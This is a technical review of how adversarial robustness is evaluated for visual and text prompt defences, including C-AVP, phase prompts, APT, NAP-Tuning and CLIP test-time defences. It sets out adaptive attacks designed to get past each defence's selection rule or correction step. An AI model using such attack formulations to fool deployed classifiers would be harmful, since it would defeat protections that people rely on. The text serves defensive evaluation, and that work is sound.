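Since one pattern had too little capacity, Chen and colleagues next trained a separate prompt $v^{(i)}$ for each class $i$. At test time nobody knows the right class, so the system makes one copy of the image with each prompt. It takes from each copy only the confidence in that prompt's own class, and answers with the highest:

$$s_i(x) = f_i\left(x+v^{(i)}\right), \qquad \text{answer} = \arg\max_i s_i(x)$$

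Training each prompt only on images of its own class works poorly, giving 19.69% clean accuracy and 13.91% accuracy under PGD-10. A prompt trained only on cats pushes the model to classify any image as a cat, so nearly every test image gets the label of whichever prompt is added to it.

Their full method, class-wise adversarial visual prompting (C-AVP), adds three penalties that tie the prompts together. For an image of class $y$, they push the system to satisfy these conditions:

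- The confidence in $y$ under $y$'s prompt exceeds the confidence in any other class $k$ under $k$'s prompt, so that the selection rule picks $y$.
- Under another class's prompt, the network still prefers $y$ to that prompt's class.
- The confidence in $y$ is higher under $y$'s prompt than under any other prompt.

With these penalties, clean accuracy rose to 57.57%. Robust accuracy was 34.75% under PGD-10 and 33.63% under PGD-100.

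However, the training objective as written never exposes the selection rule to an attack. Its adversarial term attacks only the copy that carries the true class's prompt, and the formulas for all three penalties use clean images.

### Attacking the selection rule

An attacker who knows about the rule doesn't need to make any single copy misclassify the image. It is enough that one wrong class, under its own prompt, scores higher than the right class under its prompt:

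$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\left[\max_{k \neq y} f_k\left(x+\delta+v^{(k)}\right) - f_y\left(x+\delta+v^{(y)}\right)\right]$$

The attack succeeds when the expression in brackets is positive. This is essentially the first C-AVP penalty with the sign reversed.

A small example with three classes shows why attacking only the true class's copy can fail. The image belongs to class A, and the attacker controls two pixels. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the changes to them as fractions of the budget, so that each lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the three scores that the rule compares are

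$$s_A = 0.60 - 0.12d_1 + 0.02d_2$$
$$s_B = 0.35 + 0.05d_1$$
$$s_C = 0.40 + 0.02d_1 + 0.20d_2$$

An attack on the copy with A's prompt is optimized only to lower $s_A$, so it sets $d_1 = 1$ and $d_2 = -1$. Because C is the strongest rival, an attack on the whole rule raises $s_C - s_A$, so it sets $d_1 = d_2 = 1$.

| Image | A under A's prompt | B under B's prompt | C under C's prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
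| Original | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.40 | A |
| Attack on the copy with A's prompt | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.22 | A |
| Attack on the selection rule | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.62 | C |

The two attacks differ only in the second pixel, where the narrower one does 0.04 better on A's copy but 0.40 worse on C's copy. The narrower attack may still make A's copy misclassify the image, for example by raising its confidence in B to 0.48. But the rule doesn't use B's score under A's prompt, so the system still outputs A. Success therefore has to be checked on the complete system, because checking A's copy alone would count this failed attack as a success, an error in the other direction.

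The scores $s_i$ are a deterministic function from pixels to one number per class, so AutoAttack can run on them directly. Each step takes one forward pass per class, which means ten on CIFAR-10. A targeted attack needs only two, one for the true class's copy and one for the target's, because the system's answer is wrong once the target's score exceeds the true class's, whatever the other scores are.

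The function should return the logarithms of the confidences. Taking logarithms doesn't change which class has the highest confidence, and computing them directly from the logits avoids rounding that can make the gradient zero. If the function returns plain confidences, cross-entropy applies a second softmax to numbers between 0 and 1. With ten classes, the correct class then gets a probability of at most 23%, and the attack pushes toward all the other classes at once. Comparing raw logits across copies would not solve this, because each copy has its own softmax, so the ranking could change.

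Chen and colleagues don't say whether their attack went through the selection rule. They describe it only as PGD with different numbers of steps at 8/255, so it could have targeted the full rule, the copy of the image with the true class's prompt, or the network without a prompt. Their definition of robust accuracy for the universal prompt refers to prompted adversarial examples "against the victim model", which could mean images computed without any prompt. The small drop between 10 and 100 steps shows only that the attack had nearly converged, not which function it targeted. They report no AutoAttack result.

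### Phase and amplitude prompts

A later class-wise defence reports much higher numbers. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Phase and Amplitude-Aware Prompting*, put the prompts into the image's Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. The amplitude $\xi$ gives the strength of each wave and the phase $\phi$ gives its position. Phase carries most of the structure in a picture, while amplitude carries more of the texture. The prompted image for class $k$ is

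$$T_k(x) = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\left(\phi_x + p_{\phi,k},\; \xi_x + w\,p_{\xi,k}\right)$$

where $p_{\phi,k}$ and $p_{\xi,k}$ are the class's two prompts, $w$ is a weight set during training and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the result back into pixels. To avoid trying every prompt, the system first classifies the bare image and then applies the prompts of the predicted class. On both naturally trained networks in the study, the learned weight $w$ was 0, so the defence there consists of phase prompts alone.

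On CIFAR-10 with a naturally trained ResNet-18, the defence had 87.12% clean accuracy, 80.27% against C&W, 66.22% against DDN and 37.34% under AutoAttack at 8/255. C&W here is Carlini and Wagner's original attack, which, unlike the PGD variant of the same name, searches for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that fools the model. DDN also searches for a small $\ell_2$ change.

These attacks apparently targeted the network without the prompts. Xu and colleagues introduce a separate adaptive experiment by supposing that the prompts "could be leaked to attackers", which implies that the attackers did not have them in the earlier attacks.

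The C&W result supports the same conclusion. Xu and colleagues state a perturbation budget only for AutoAttack. C&W reduced an adversarially trained network to 0.84% accuracy, although that network kept 44.94% under AutoAttack. An attack that can keep enlarging its perturbation should also bring the prompted model's accuracy close to zero if it has access to the whole model.

Their own control experiment with Gaussian blur is even more telling:

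| Step applied to the attacked image | Clean | AutoAttack | C&W | DDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.83% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gaussian blur, no prompt | 70.57% | 25.92% | 56.79% | 40.10% |
| Class-wise phase prompts | 87.12% | 37.34% | 80.27% | 66.22% |

Xu and colleagues ran this test to show that the prompts do more than blur edges. The prompts do score higher than blurring, but blurring alone, which involves no training, restores 57% accuracy against C&W. C&W stops just beyond the bare network's decision boundary, so almost any later change to the image may push it back across. AutoAttack uses the full budget and goes further past the boundary, which would explain why less accuracy is recovered. One universal pair of prompts, without selection by class, reached 31.81% under AutoAttack, so choosing prompts by class accounts for less than six points of the 37.34%.

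The prompted model's 61.38% accuracy on the black-box test is little evidence of its true robustness, because the attack is too weak. The test runs Square with 200 queries, compared with 5,000 in AutoAttack, and the undefended network still kept 22.10% accuracy.

### What the adaptive attacks leave standing

Xu and colleagues' adaptive attack computes its gradient through the true class's prompts:

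$$\max_{\delta}\; L\left(f(T_y(x+\delta)), y\right)$$

AdaA20 runs this attack for 20 steps and AdaA40 runs it for 40. The researchers retrained each defence on a ten-step version of the attack before testing, so the prompts that scored 80.27% against C&W were never tested against AdaA20 or AdaA40.

| Backbone and prompts | Clean | AdaA20 | AdaA40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturally trained, C-AVP | 77.74% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
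| Naturally trained, phase and amplitude | 90.44% | 27.95% | 17.64% |
| Adversarially trained, C-AVP | 83.08% | 45.32% | 45.08% |
| Adversarially trained, phase and amplitude | 84.70% | 47.94% | 47.04% |

On the naturally trained network, doubling the number of attack steps cut the remaining accuracy by more than a third. The attack had clearly not converged, so 17.64% is a loose upper bound on accuracy under attack, and several hundred steps with restarts might lower it a lot.

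The attack also omits the selection step. It uses the true class's prompts, but the change to the image may lead the bare network to predict another class, and the system would then apply different prompts. Xu and colleagues do not state which prompts they applied when scoring the attacked images.

A complete attack would run once for each class $k$. It looks for a change that makes the bare network choose $k$ and also makes the network misclassify the image with $k$'s prompts. With $z_j$ for the logits, the loss is the smaller of the two margins:

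$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \min\left\{ z_k(x+\delta) - \max_{j \neq k} z_j(x+\delta),\;\; \max_{j \neq y} z_j(T_k(x+\delta)) - z_y(T_k(x+\delta)) \right\}$$

If this is positive for any $k$, the image is not robust. The case $k = y$ matters as much as the others, because the attacker may do best by leaving the initial prediction correct and making only the final one wrong. No published result covers this attack.

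The same study reports the missing AutoAttack figures for C-AVP, but they don't test the defence because the attack seems to have targeted only the bare network in both tests. With C-AVP's own rule for selecting the prompt, a retrained version had 52.17% clean accuracy and 32.26% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the prompt apparently chosen from the bare network's prediction, the figures were 92.67% and 0.61%.

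The 32.26% is close to the 33.63% to 34.75% that Chen and colleagues originally reported, and clean accuracy is also similar. Since an attack without the prompts gives a similar result, their own attack may have left the prompts out too. The 0.01% under the adaptive attack adds to this suspicion but doesn't confirm it. The model in that test had much higher clean accuracy, which suggests different training or a different selection rule, and attacking the true class's copy is not the right test for C-AVP's rule. C-AVP's robustness is best treated as unconfirmed until someone attacks all ten copies together.

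### Prompts on robust backbones

The adaptive results on the adversarially trained ResNet-18 look more reliable, since accuracy fell by less than a point when the attack went from 20 to 40 steps. But most of that robustness comes from the backbone. Without prompts, the network kept 44.94% accuracy under AutoAttack and 46.82% under an unnamed attack in another of Xu and colleagues' experiments. With prompts, it kept 47.04% under AdaA40, so the prompts may have added about two points or nothing.

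The prompts had appeared to raise accuracy by more than seven points, to 52.31%, when AutoAttack targeted the bare network. Gaussian blur without any prompt scored higher on that test, at 55.51%. Running AutoAttack through the prompts and the selection step, on the same images used for the unprompted network, would show whether the prompts improve robustness.

In *Exploring Visual Prompting*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found that prompted models inherited robustness from adversarially pretrained ImageNet backbones. They trained universal prompts for eight other datasets. However, they tested robustness only with FGSM and do not specify whether its gradient passed through the prompt.

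Their measure also makes the results look better than they are. They count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, so a model can score well by being right about very few. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives robust accuracy in the usual sense:

| Dataset and backbone | Clean | Reported "adversarial accuracy" | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 3.53% | 75.07% | 2.6% |
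| Oxford Pets, ResNet-50 | 27.15% | 38.53% | 10.5% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 34.47% | 61.67% | 21.3% |
| EuroSAT, Wide ResNet-50-2 | 55.59% | 53.87% | 29.9% |

The CIFAR-100 row assigns ImageNet labels to the new classes at random, and the other rows use an assignment that improves during training. Li and colleagues add a step that merges groups of ImageNet labels before the assignment. This step usually raises clean accuracy by a few points, but no combination in the study correctly classifies more than 33% of all images under attack, even with this one-step attack.

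Adversarial training of the prompt brought little further improvement. On a set of flower photographs, it raised the reported figure from 34.36% to 53.27%, but as a share of all images the rise was only from 6.1% to 8.6%. On Oxford Pets, the share of all images fell from 10.5% to 9.2%. Adversarial training also took about six times as long.

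## Evaluating learned text prompts for CLIP

A learned text prompt changes the class vectors that CLIP compares the image with, but not the image itself. Those vectors also define the loss that an attacker maximises, so an attacker has to choose a text prompt for the attack. If the defended model uses a learned prompt, the obvious default, "a photo of a" followed by the class name, produces a base-model attack.

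### How the text prompt steers the attack

Let $z$ be the image's vector, $w_i$ the vector for class $i$ and $p_i$ the probability that CLIP gives that class. Ignoring the normalisation of $z$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_z L = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(\sum_i p_i w_i - w_y\right)$$

Each attack step pushes the image's vector away from the correct class and towards the most likely wrong classes. Backpropagation through the frozen image encoder turns this direction into pixel changes. Changing the prompt changes the direction, even though the encoder stays the same.

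With only two classes, $y$ and $k$, the classifier is right when the margin $d \cdot z$ is positive, where $d = w_y - w_k$. Suppose the pixel budget lets the attacker move $z$ by a distance $r$ in any direction. Moving $z$ directly against $d$ lowers the margin by $r\|d\|$. An attacker using a different prompt moves $z$ against a different vector $d'$, at an angle $\theta$ to $d$, and lowers the margin by only $r\|d\|\cos\theta$. If the margin is 0.05, $r\|d\|$ is 0.08 and the angle is 60°, an attack using the classifier's own prompt succeeds by lowering the margin to −0.03, while an attack using the other prompt fails because the margin is still 0.01.

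With a fixed learned prompt, the evaluator computes the class vectors once and uses them as the weights of a final linear layer, so AutoAttack can treat the model as an ordinary classifier. If the prompt depends on the image, the class vectors change with the pixels, so the gradient has to pass through the text encoder too.

### Crossing attack prompts with inference prompts

*One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Guan et al., 2024) measures how much the choice matters by running PGD-100 on CLIP with six different prompts and testing each resulting set of images with all six. The table gives robust accuracy averaged over 11 datasets, apparently at 4/255. Each row is a prompt used by the classifier, and each column is one used by the attacker.

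| Classifier's prompt | Class name only | "a photo of a" | "an image of a" | "this is a photo of a" | Random letters | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | **9.97%** | 10.47% | 10.53% | 10.62% | 12.18% | 11.25% |
| "a photo of a" | 11.32% | **10.40%** | 10.59% | 10.67% | 13.61% | 12.56% |
| "an image of a" | 11.16% | 10.47% | **10.42%** | 10.71% | 13.40% | 12.36% |
| "this is a photo of a" | 11.45% | **10.55%** | 10.70% | 10.61% | 13.81% | 12.61% |
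| Random letters | 9.52% | 9.72% | 9.73% | 9.77% | **8.53%** | 9.59% |
| Random numbers | 9.89% | 10.16% | 10.16% | 10.23% | 11.07% | **9.40%** |

Bold marks the strongest attack in each row. Attacking with the matching prompt is strongest in five of the six rows and 0.06 points weaker than the best attack in the sixth. Attacks with the three ordinary phrases are nearly equal in strength, while attacks with random letters are up to 3.3 points weaker.

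The choice matters far more for prompts trained to be robust. Li and colleagues' method, Adversarial Prompt Tuning (APT), puts trainable vectors in front of the class name, either the same ones for every class or a separate set for each. They attacked the trained models at 4/255 with the learned prompt and with the six prompts above:

| Attacker's prompt | APT, shared vectors | APT, separate vectors |
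|---|---|---|
| The learned prompt | 24.76% | 27.05% |
| "a photo of a" | 35.30% | 42.09% |
| The other five | 35.26% to 37.92% | 42.04% to 44.17% |

With hand-written prompts, the same backbone kept 10.34% accuracy when the attack used those same prompts. APT therefore gains 14.4 and 16.7 points. Attacking with "a photo of a" instead would have inflated these gains to 25.0 and 31.8 points.

Li and colleagues use this comparison to argue that the learned prompt does not mask gradients. The comparison supports them, because attacks computed with other prompts would often beat the direct attack if it did. It is weaker evidence about an attacker who does not know the prompt. None of the six substitutes was a trained prompt, and an attacker who knows the task could train one on similar data. That prompt's class vectors would probably be closer to the defended model's, so 35% is probably too high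 even for an attacker who does not know the learned prompt.

An evaluator should first match the prompts. They can then repeat the attack with a few other prompts and count only the images the model classifies correctly under every attack. The attack should come from Li and colleagues' released code, because their printed pseudocode swaps the minimum and maximum when clipping the image, which would set every pixel to zero.

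### What APT adds to its backbone

By default APT trains 16 vectors of 512 numbers each, or 8,192 parameters if all classes share them. For each batch, APT perturbs the images with three-step PGD using the current prompt, then updates the vectors on the perturbed images.

Li and colleagues also tried generating the training attacks with a fixed prompt, "a photo of a". With 16 training images per class, shared vectors then reached 12.30% accuracy at 4/255, compared with 20.19% when the attack used the learned prompt. Separate vectors reached 11.13% and 20.68%, respectively. Hand-written prompts already gave 10.3%, so fixing the prompt in the attack removed most of the benefit, much as leaving out the prompt tokens did in Eskandar and colleagues' baselines. Letting the attacker also alter the text vectors during training brought no clear further gain.

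For the backbone, Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's original image encoder with one already tuned with TeCoA, a method that adversarially trains the encoder on ImageNet. Without such an encoder, APT either failed to improve on hand-written prompts or collapsed during training. This makes sense geometrically, because a text prompt can change the class vectors but cannot stop a small pixel change from moving the image's vector a long way.

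The next table shows averages over the 11 datasets after training on all available data, or 100 images per class for ImageNet. Every row uses TeCoA encoders.

| Trained part | Clean, 1/255 model | PGD-100, 1/255 | Clean, 4/255 model | PGD-100, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (hand-written prompts) | 45.2% | 32.1% | 33.0% | 10.3% | 8.6% |
| Pixel prompt | 50.6% | 39.0% | 34.4% | 13.1% | Not reported |
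| Linear head | 71.1% | 56.9% | 54.9% | 27.5% | Not reported |
| APT, shared vectors | 70.9% | 54.3% | 54.9% | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| APT, separate vectors | 73.5% | 57.1% | 59.4% | 27.0% | 22.5% |

APT still improves robustness under AutoAttack, though the gain for the version with separate vectors falls from 16.7 points to 13.9. But a linear head on the same encoder is about equally robust under PGD. A text prompt is one way to choose the weights of a linear classifier, and the robust features come from the encoder.

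APT has higher clean accuracy than the linear head when it uses separate vectors, and it needs less data when it uses shared ones. With one training image per class, shared vectors kept 11.4% accuracy at 4/255, against 8.5% for the linear head. Separate vectors kept only 8.1%, less than hand-written prompts. The pixel prompt is a weaker comparison, because Li and colleagues trained it on attacks computed without the prompt.

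Some of APT's gain also comes from ordinary adaptation to each dataset. As a control, Li and colleagues trained the same shared vectors on clean images. With 16 images per class at 4/255, adversarial training gave robust accuracy about 6.9 points higher than this control on average, but clean accuracy 3.8 points lower. The total gain in robust accuracy over hand-written prompts was 9.9 points, so about three points came from fitting the prompt to the dataset.

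### AdvPT and NAP-Tuning

AdvPT (2023) also learns a text prompt but uses ordinary CLIP encoders. Its original attack maximized the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the image encoder's features for the clean and attacked images. The attack used neither the text prompt nor the class label, so the adversarial images were the same whatever prompt AdvPT had learned. The published robustness therefore applied only to attacks on plain CLIP.

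Some of the same researchers later ran a stronger test in *NAP-Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), putting the learned text vectors into the attack's loss. AdvPT changes nothing on the image side, so this is an end-to-end attack on it. The table shows averages for ViT-B/16 at 1/255, calculated from the results for the 11 datasets. CWA is a transfer attack. FAP is a 2024 method that trains linked prompts for both encoders from a few examples.

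| Model | Clean | CWA | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 65.3% | 57.6% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| AdvPT | 73.9% | 68.2% | 4.4% | 0.1% |
| FAP | 68.1% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 2.1% |
| NAP-Tuning | 73.5% | 71.5% | 49.9% | 48.9% |

AdvPT beats undefended CLIP by 10.6 points under the transfer attack, but most of that gap is also present on clean images, where it leads by 8.6 points. Under PGD, which includes the prompt in the attack, AdvPT does slightly worse than undefended CLIP, so its robustness claim does not hold against such attacks.

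Zhang and colleagues report that NAP-Tuning improves on AdvPT by 42.6 points under PGD-100 and 47.5 under AutoAttack, averaged over two backbones. However, AdvPT has almost no robustness to these attacks. On ViT-B/16, NAP-Tuning's gain over the best of the other prompt methods is about 32 points under AutoAttack.

The published averages also contain errors. NAP-Tuning's are 50.7% under PGD and 51.4% under AutoAttack, but its results on the individual datasets average 49.9% and 48.9%. The recalculated order is the expected one, since AutoAttack is the stronger attack. For five of the six comparison models, the published PGD average is the same on both backbones, although the results on individual datasets differ. With all the averages recalculated, NAP-Tuning's gains over AdvPT are 42.1 and 46.3 points, so the errors barely affect the main claim.

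Those gains come mainly from parts of NAP-Tuning other than the text prompt. It puts trainable vectors into all 12 layers of both encoders and adds "token refiners", small two-layer networks with a residual connection that are meant to remove the attack's effect from each token. The refiners are closer to adapters than to prompts. Without them, training failed to converge, and robust accuracy was 1.9% on ImageNet and 15.1% on Oxford Flowers, compared with 28.0% and 86.6% with them.

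Zhang and colleagues do not state whether the test attacks passed through the visual prompts and refiners as well as the learned text vectors. The attacks probably did, because the training attack uses the whole model and the test attack cut accuracy on Oxford Flowers from 86.5% at 1/255 to 0.1% at 8/255. That drop would be surprising if the attack's gradients had bypassed the main defence. If so, NAP-Tuning's result is much stronger evidence than AdvPT's, and the method needs no adversarially trained backbone. Checking that the attacked function contains every refiner would settle the question.

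### Few-shot and multimodal methods from 2025 and 2026

Most later methods train prompts for both encoders and usually use FAP as a baseline, but it is unclear how robust FAP is. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ViT-B/16, FAP's accuracy under AutoAttack was between 1.1% and 4.7% on every dataset, even where it had been above 60% under PGD. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, FAP scored 2.3% under AutoAttack and 0.0% under PGD. AutoAttack is the stronger attack, so its score should not be the higher one if both attacks worked and used the same images. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, found a much smaller drop on classes absent from training, from 15.0% under PGD to 12.2% under AutoAttack at 4/255. They apparently used TeCoA encoders, which may explain the difference.

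*Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces ER-APT, which changes how the training attacks work. ER-APT keeps a population of altered copies of each image. In each round, it takes a gradient step through both the image and text prompts, keeps the one-third of copies with the highest loss, and makes new ones by adding noise or blending pairs. Blending partly cancels the changes where two copies alter a pixel in opposite directions, so it adds more variety than strength. A more varied training attack may well improve robustness, but showing this requires testing with a different attack, such as AutoAttack.

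*Stabilizing Cross-Modal Bidirectional Attribution* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty when an attack changes which parts of the image and text most affect the prediction. On classes absent from training, the model had 25.44% accuracy under PGD-100, compared with 21.86% for FAP. When both methods trained on 16 ImageNet images per class, the advantage was only 0.5 points, averaged across ImageNet and ten other datasets.

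Much of the improvement on new classes comes from adding the ordinary loss on clean images. Training on adversarial images alone gave 20.25%, adding this loss raised the result to 23.38%, and the new penalties brought it to 25.44%. Feng and colleagues tested only with PGD, but their penalty acts partly on the model's gradients, which is a good reason to run AutoAttack, including Square.

Liu and colleagues' closed-loop method, whose shortened AutoAttack missed many adversarial images, has the highest reported numbers in this group. With 16 training images per class, it averaged 65.08% under PGD-100 at 1/255, against 34.61% for FAP. Other attacks in the same paper give much lower figures at the same budget:

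| Attack on the 16-image models | DTD | Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-100, main results | 57.57% | 92.01% |
| PGD-100, one random draw per step | 22.93% | 68.64% |
| PGD-100, four random draws per step | 19.28% | 60.37% |

The attacks in the first two rows should be nearly the same, yet their results on DTD differ by 35 points. Liu and colleagues mention that the lower results came from runs without a fixed random seed, so the main attack may have handled the random image views differently. Using eight restarts also lowered the main DTD result to 37.8% and accuracy on Oxford Pets from 85.2% to 54.9%.

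The stronger attack reverses the apparent benefit of training on the target dataset. With four draws per step, the 16-image models were about 9 points less robust than the model trained on ImageNet on DTD, and about 13 points less robust on Caltech101.

The prompts also account for less of the reported robustness than the method's name suggests. When Liu and colleagues removed both prompt-generating networks and the loop between them, the model still scored 35.58% on DTD and 84.46% on Caltech101 under their main attack. Much of the remaining robustness probably comes from averaging over random views, which makes the method partly a test-time defence.

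Chen and colleagues' ADAPT is unrelated to Eskandar and colleagues' method of the same name. It is a form of disentangled prompt tuning that trains decoy prompts alongside the prompt the model will use. It trains the decoys to pick up shortcuts that work only on the training classes, and pushes the main prompt's average class vector to be perpendicular to the decoys'. The table shows results at 4/255. The PGD-100 columns average 11 datasets, and the AutoAttack column averages 10, excluding ImageNet.

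| Method | Training classes, PGD-100 | New classes, PGD-100 | New classes, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, hand-written prompts | 14.62% | 16.14% | 13.18% |
| APT | 27.40% | 10.96% | 8.56% |
| Disentangled, text only | 27.48% | 15.65% | 12.59% |
| FAP | 27.96% | 16.17% | 12.19% |
| Disentangled, image and text | 28.52% | 17.76% | 13.79% |

APT nearly doubles robustness on the classes it trained on but makes the backbone less robust on new ones. The disentangled text prompt recovers most of the lost robustness but does not improve on hand-written prompts. The version with image prompts beats hand-written prompts by 1.6 points under PGD and 0.6 under AutoAttack.

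The evaluations differ enough that their headline figures are not directly comparable:

| Source and method | Backbone | Test budget | PGD steps, training / test | Other attacks | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, APT | TeCoA ViT-B/32 | 1/255, 4/255 | 3 / 100 | CW, AutoAttack | Learned text prompt |
| Zhang and colleagues, NAP-Tuning | Ordinary ViT-B/16 and B/32 | 1/255; up to 8/255 on one dataset | 5 / 100 | AutoAttack, two transfer attacks | Learned text vectors; image-side parts not specified |
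| Liu and colleagues, closed loop | Ordinary ViT-B/32 and B/16 | 1/255; some tests at 2/255 and 4/255 | 2 / 10 or 100 | CW, two APGD attacks, averaged gradients | Whole model, according to the paper, but results conflict |
| Feng and colleagues, attribution penalty | Ordinary ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | 2 / 100 | None | Not specified |
| Chen and colleagues, disentangled prompts | ViT-B/32, apparently TeCoA | 1/255, 4/255 | 3 / 100 | CW, AutoAttack on new classes | Learned text prompt |

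### From 1/255 to 4/255

APT's gain is smaller at the larger budget. Separate vectors add 25.0 points under PGD-100 at 1/255 and 16.7 at 4/255. The encoders and prompts differ between budgets, so these figures do not measure how well a model trained for 1/255 would withstand a stronger attack.

On Oxford Flowers, the accuracy under attack of a NAP-Tuning model trained at 1/255 fell from 86.5% to 17.1% when the test budget rose to 4/255. Training at 4/255 instead raised accuracy at that budget to 55.9%, but lowered clean accuracy from 96.1% to 87.5%. Ordinary CLIP kept only 3.2% at 1/255 and should do no better at 4/255, so the gain over it at 4/255 is more than 50 points. This result comes from one dataset and was not tested with AutoAttack.

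The closed-loop method appears to be the most robust. Under the two APGD attacks, its accuracy on Oxford Pets fell only from 78.60% at 1/255 to 68.93% at 4/255, while FAP's fell from 30.19% to 12.27%. But such a slow decline on an ordinary CLIP backbone may mean that the random views made the attack less effective. Repeating the attack at 4/255 with restarts, and with gradients averaged over several draws of the views, would better test whether the gain is real.

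## Prompts and corrections computed at test time

A test-time defence runs a new optimisation or correction on every image, often with random steps, so it needs an attack designed for it, unlike a text prompt that stays fixed after training. Such defences have become common for CLIP, but most of their developers computed the main attacks on CLIP alone, without the defence.

### Tuning a prompt for each image

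The correct label is unknown at test time, so TAPT and R-TPT tune the prompt to make the model more confident. They measure confidence by entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Both methods also use randomly altered copies of the image, called views. Cropping or distorting an adversarial image often weakens the attack, so the model still classifies many of the views correctly.

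Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *TAPT*, start with prompts that they trained adversarially on ImageNet. For each test image, TAPT then takes these steps:

1. Make 63 random crops and flips and add the original, giving 64 views.
2. Keep the 10% of views with the lowest entropy.
3. Average the predictions for those views and compute the entropy of the average, $H(\bar p)$.
4. Compare the mean and variance of the views' embeddings at each layer with stored values from ImageNet. One stored set comes from adversarially trained prompts ($L_{adv}$ is the distance to it) and the other from ordinary prompts ($L_{clean}$).
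5. Take one optimiser step on the prompts to reduce $H(\bar p) + 0.5\,L_{adv} + 0.5\,L_{clean}$.
6. Classify the image with the new prompts, then reset them.

The reset is essential. When Wang and colleagues never reset the prompts, robust accuracy on ImageNet fell from 49.92% to 0.48%.

Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, tune only the text prompt and use a different objective. They split the entropy of the average over a set $B$ of selected views into two parts:

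$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\left[H(p^b) + \mathrm{KL}(p^b \,\|\, \bar p)\right]$$

The KL term rewards predictions that match the average across views, which is harmful when the attacked original dominates that average. Suppose there are two classes, and the original gives the right one a probability of 5% while a crop gives it 80%. The average is 42.5%, so lowering the entropy of the average pushes both views towards the wrong class. Without the KL term, each view's prediction shifts further towards the class it already favours, and the crop has the stronger effect because its prediction is less certain.

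After one step on this objective, R-TPT averages the predictions for all 64 views, giving more weight to views whose embeddings lie close to their nearest neighbours. An attacked original image usually lies apart from its views, so its weight is close to zero.

Nearly all of the robustness comes from this averaging. On a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, over eight datasets, robust accuracy was 3.6% with prompt tuning alone and 41.3% with plain averaging alone. Weighted averaging gave 44.3%, and adding prompt tuning raised that to 45.8%. *Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) found that tuning added even less on a larger model, raising accuracy from 61.55% to 61.92%. An attack on R-TPT therefore has to defeat the averaging first.

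TAPT depends more on its tuning. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack was 21.16% with the starting prompts. Minimising entropy alone raised this to 38.25%, matching the stored values alone raised it to 28.74%, and doing both raised it to 48.18%.

### Correcting the image or its embedding

Test-time counterattack (TTC) changes the image instead of the prompt. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, noticed that a little random noise moves the embedding of an adversarial image less than that of a clean one. They call this "false stability" and use it to decide when to act. With $f$ for the image encoder and $n$ for random noise of up to 4/255, TTC computes

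$$\tau = \frac{\|f(x+n) - f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

If $\tau$ is at least 0.2, TTC treats the image as clean and classifies it with the noise still added. If $\tau$ is lower, TTC runs PGD on the image to push its embedding as far as possible from where it started:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 4/255} \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|$$

This counterattack needs no label. It takes two steps in the tests at 1/255 and five in the tests at 4/255. The final change is a weighted average of the intermediate ones. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that the number of steps is hard to choose when the defender does not know the attack's budget.

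The decision rule, or gate, matters because the counterattack also damages clean images. In Malik and colleagues' tests, clean accuracy was 76.1% for undefended CLIP, 61.7% with TTC, and 21.3% with the counterattack applied to every image. *TTP* (2025) also reports that the gate detects attacks poorly across datasets and architectures, and *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (CVPR 2026) criticises the gate because it cannot adapt to an attack's severity.

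Malik and colleagues propose a different gate. They found that false stability reverses under strong noise, which moves adversarial embeddings further than clean ones. They add noise of 24/255 and apply TTC's correction only when the embedding moves far. This raised TTC's clean accuracy to 73.2% and barely changed its accuracy under attack.

ATAC leaves the image alone and corrects its embedding. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, make five fixed copies of the image, one flipped and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. They subtract each copy's embedding $f_{x_i}$ from the original's, $f_x$, and average the five differences to get $\bar d$. The gate $\tau$ is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and $\bar d$. When it exceeds 0.85, ATAC replaces the embedding with

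$$f^* = f_x + 7\bar d$$

As printed, this moves the embedding away from the copies, although the method's reasoning requires moving it towards them. The published pseudocode for attacking ATAC has the same sign, so anyone rerunning the attack should check that it matches the working defence.

### Results from attacks that leave out the defence

The headline results use different datasets and backbones and are not directly comparable:

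| Defence | Datasets | Attack | Undefended CLIP | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPT, separate image and text prompts | 11 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 0.1% | 53.8% |
| R-TPT | 7 | PGD-100, 4/255 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| TTC | 16 | PGD-10, 4/255 | 0.09% | 20.63% |
| ATAC | 13 | PGD-10, 4/255 | 0.11% | 80.94% |

R-TPT's published average over eight datasets is 41.2%. The recalculated average leaves out Aircraft because the attack evidently did not run on that dataset. Each method's robust accuracy there is identical to its clean accuracy, even for undefended CLIP.

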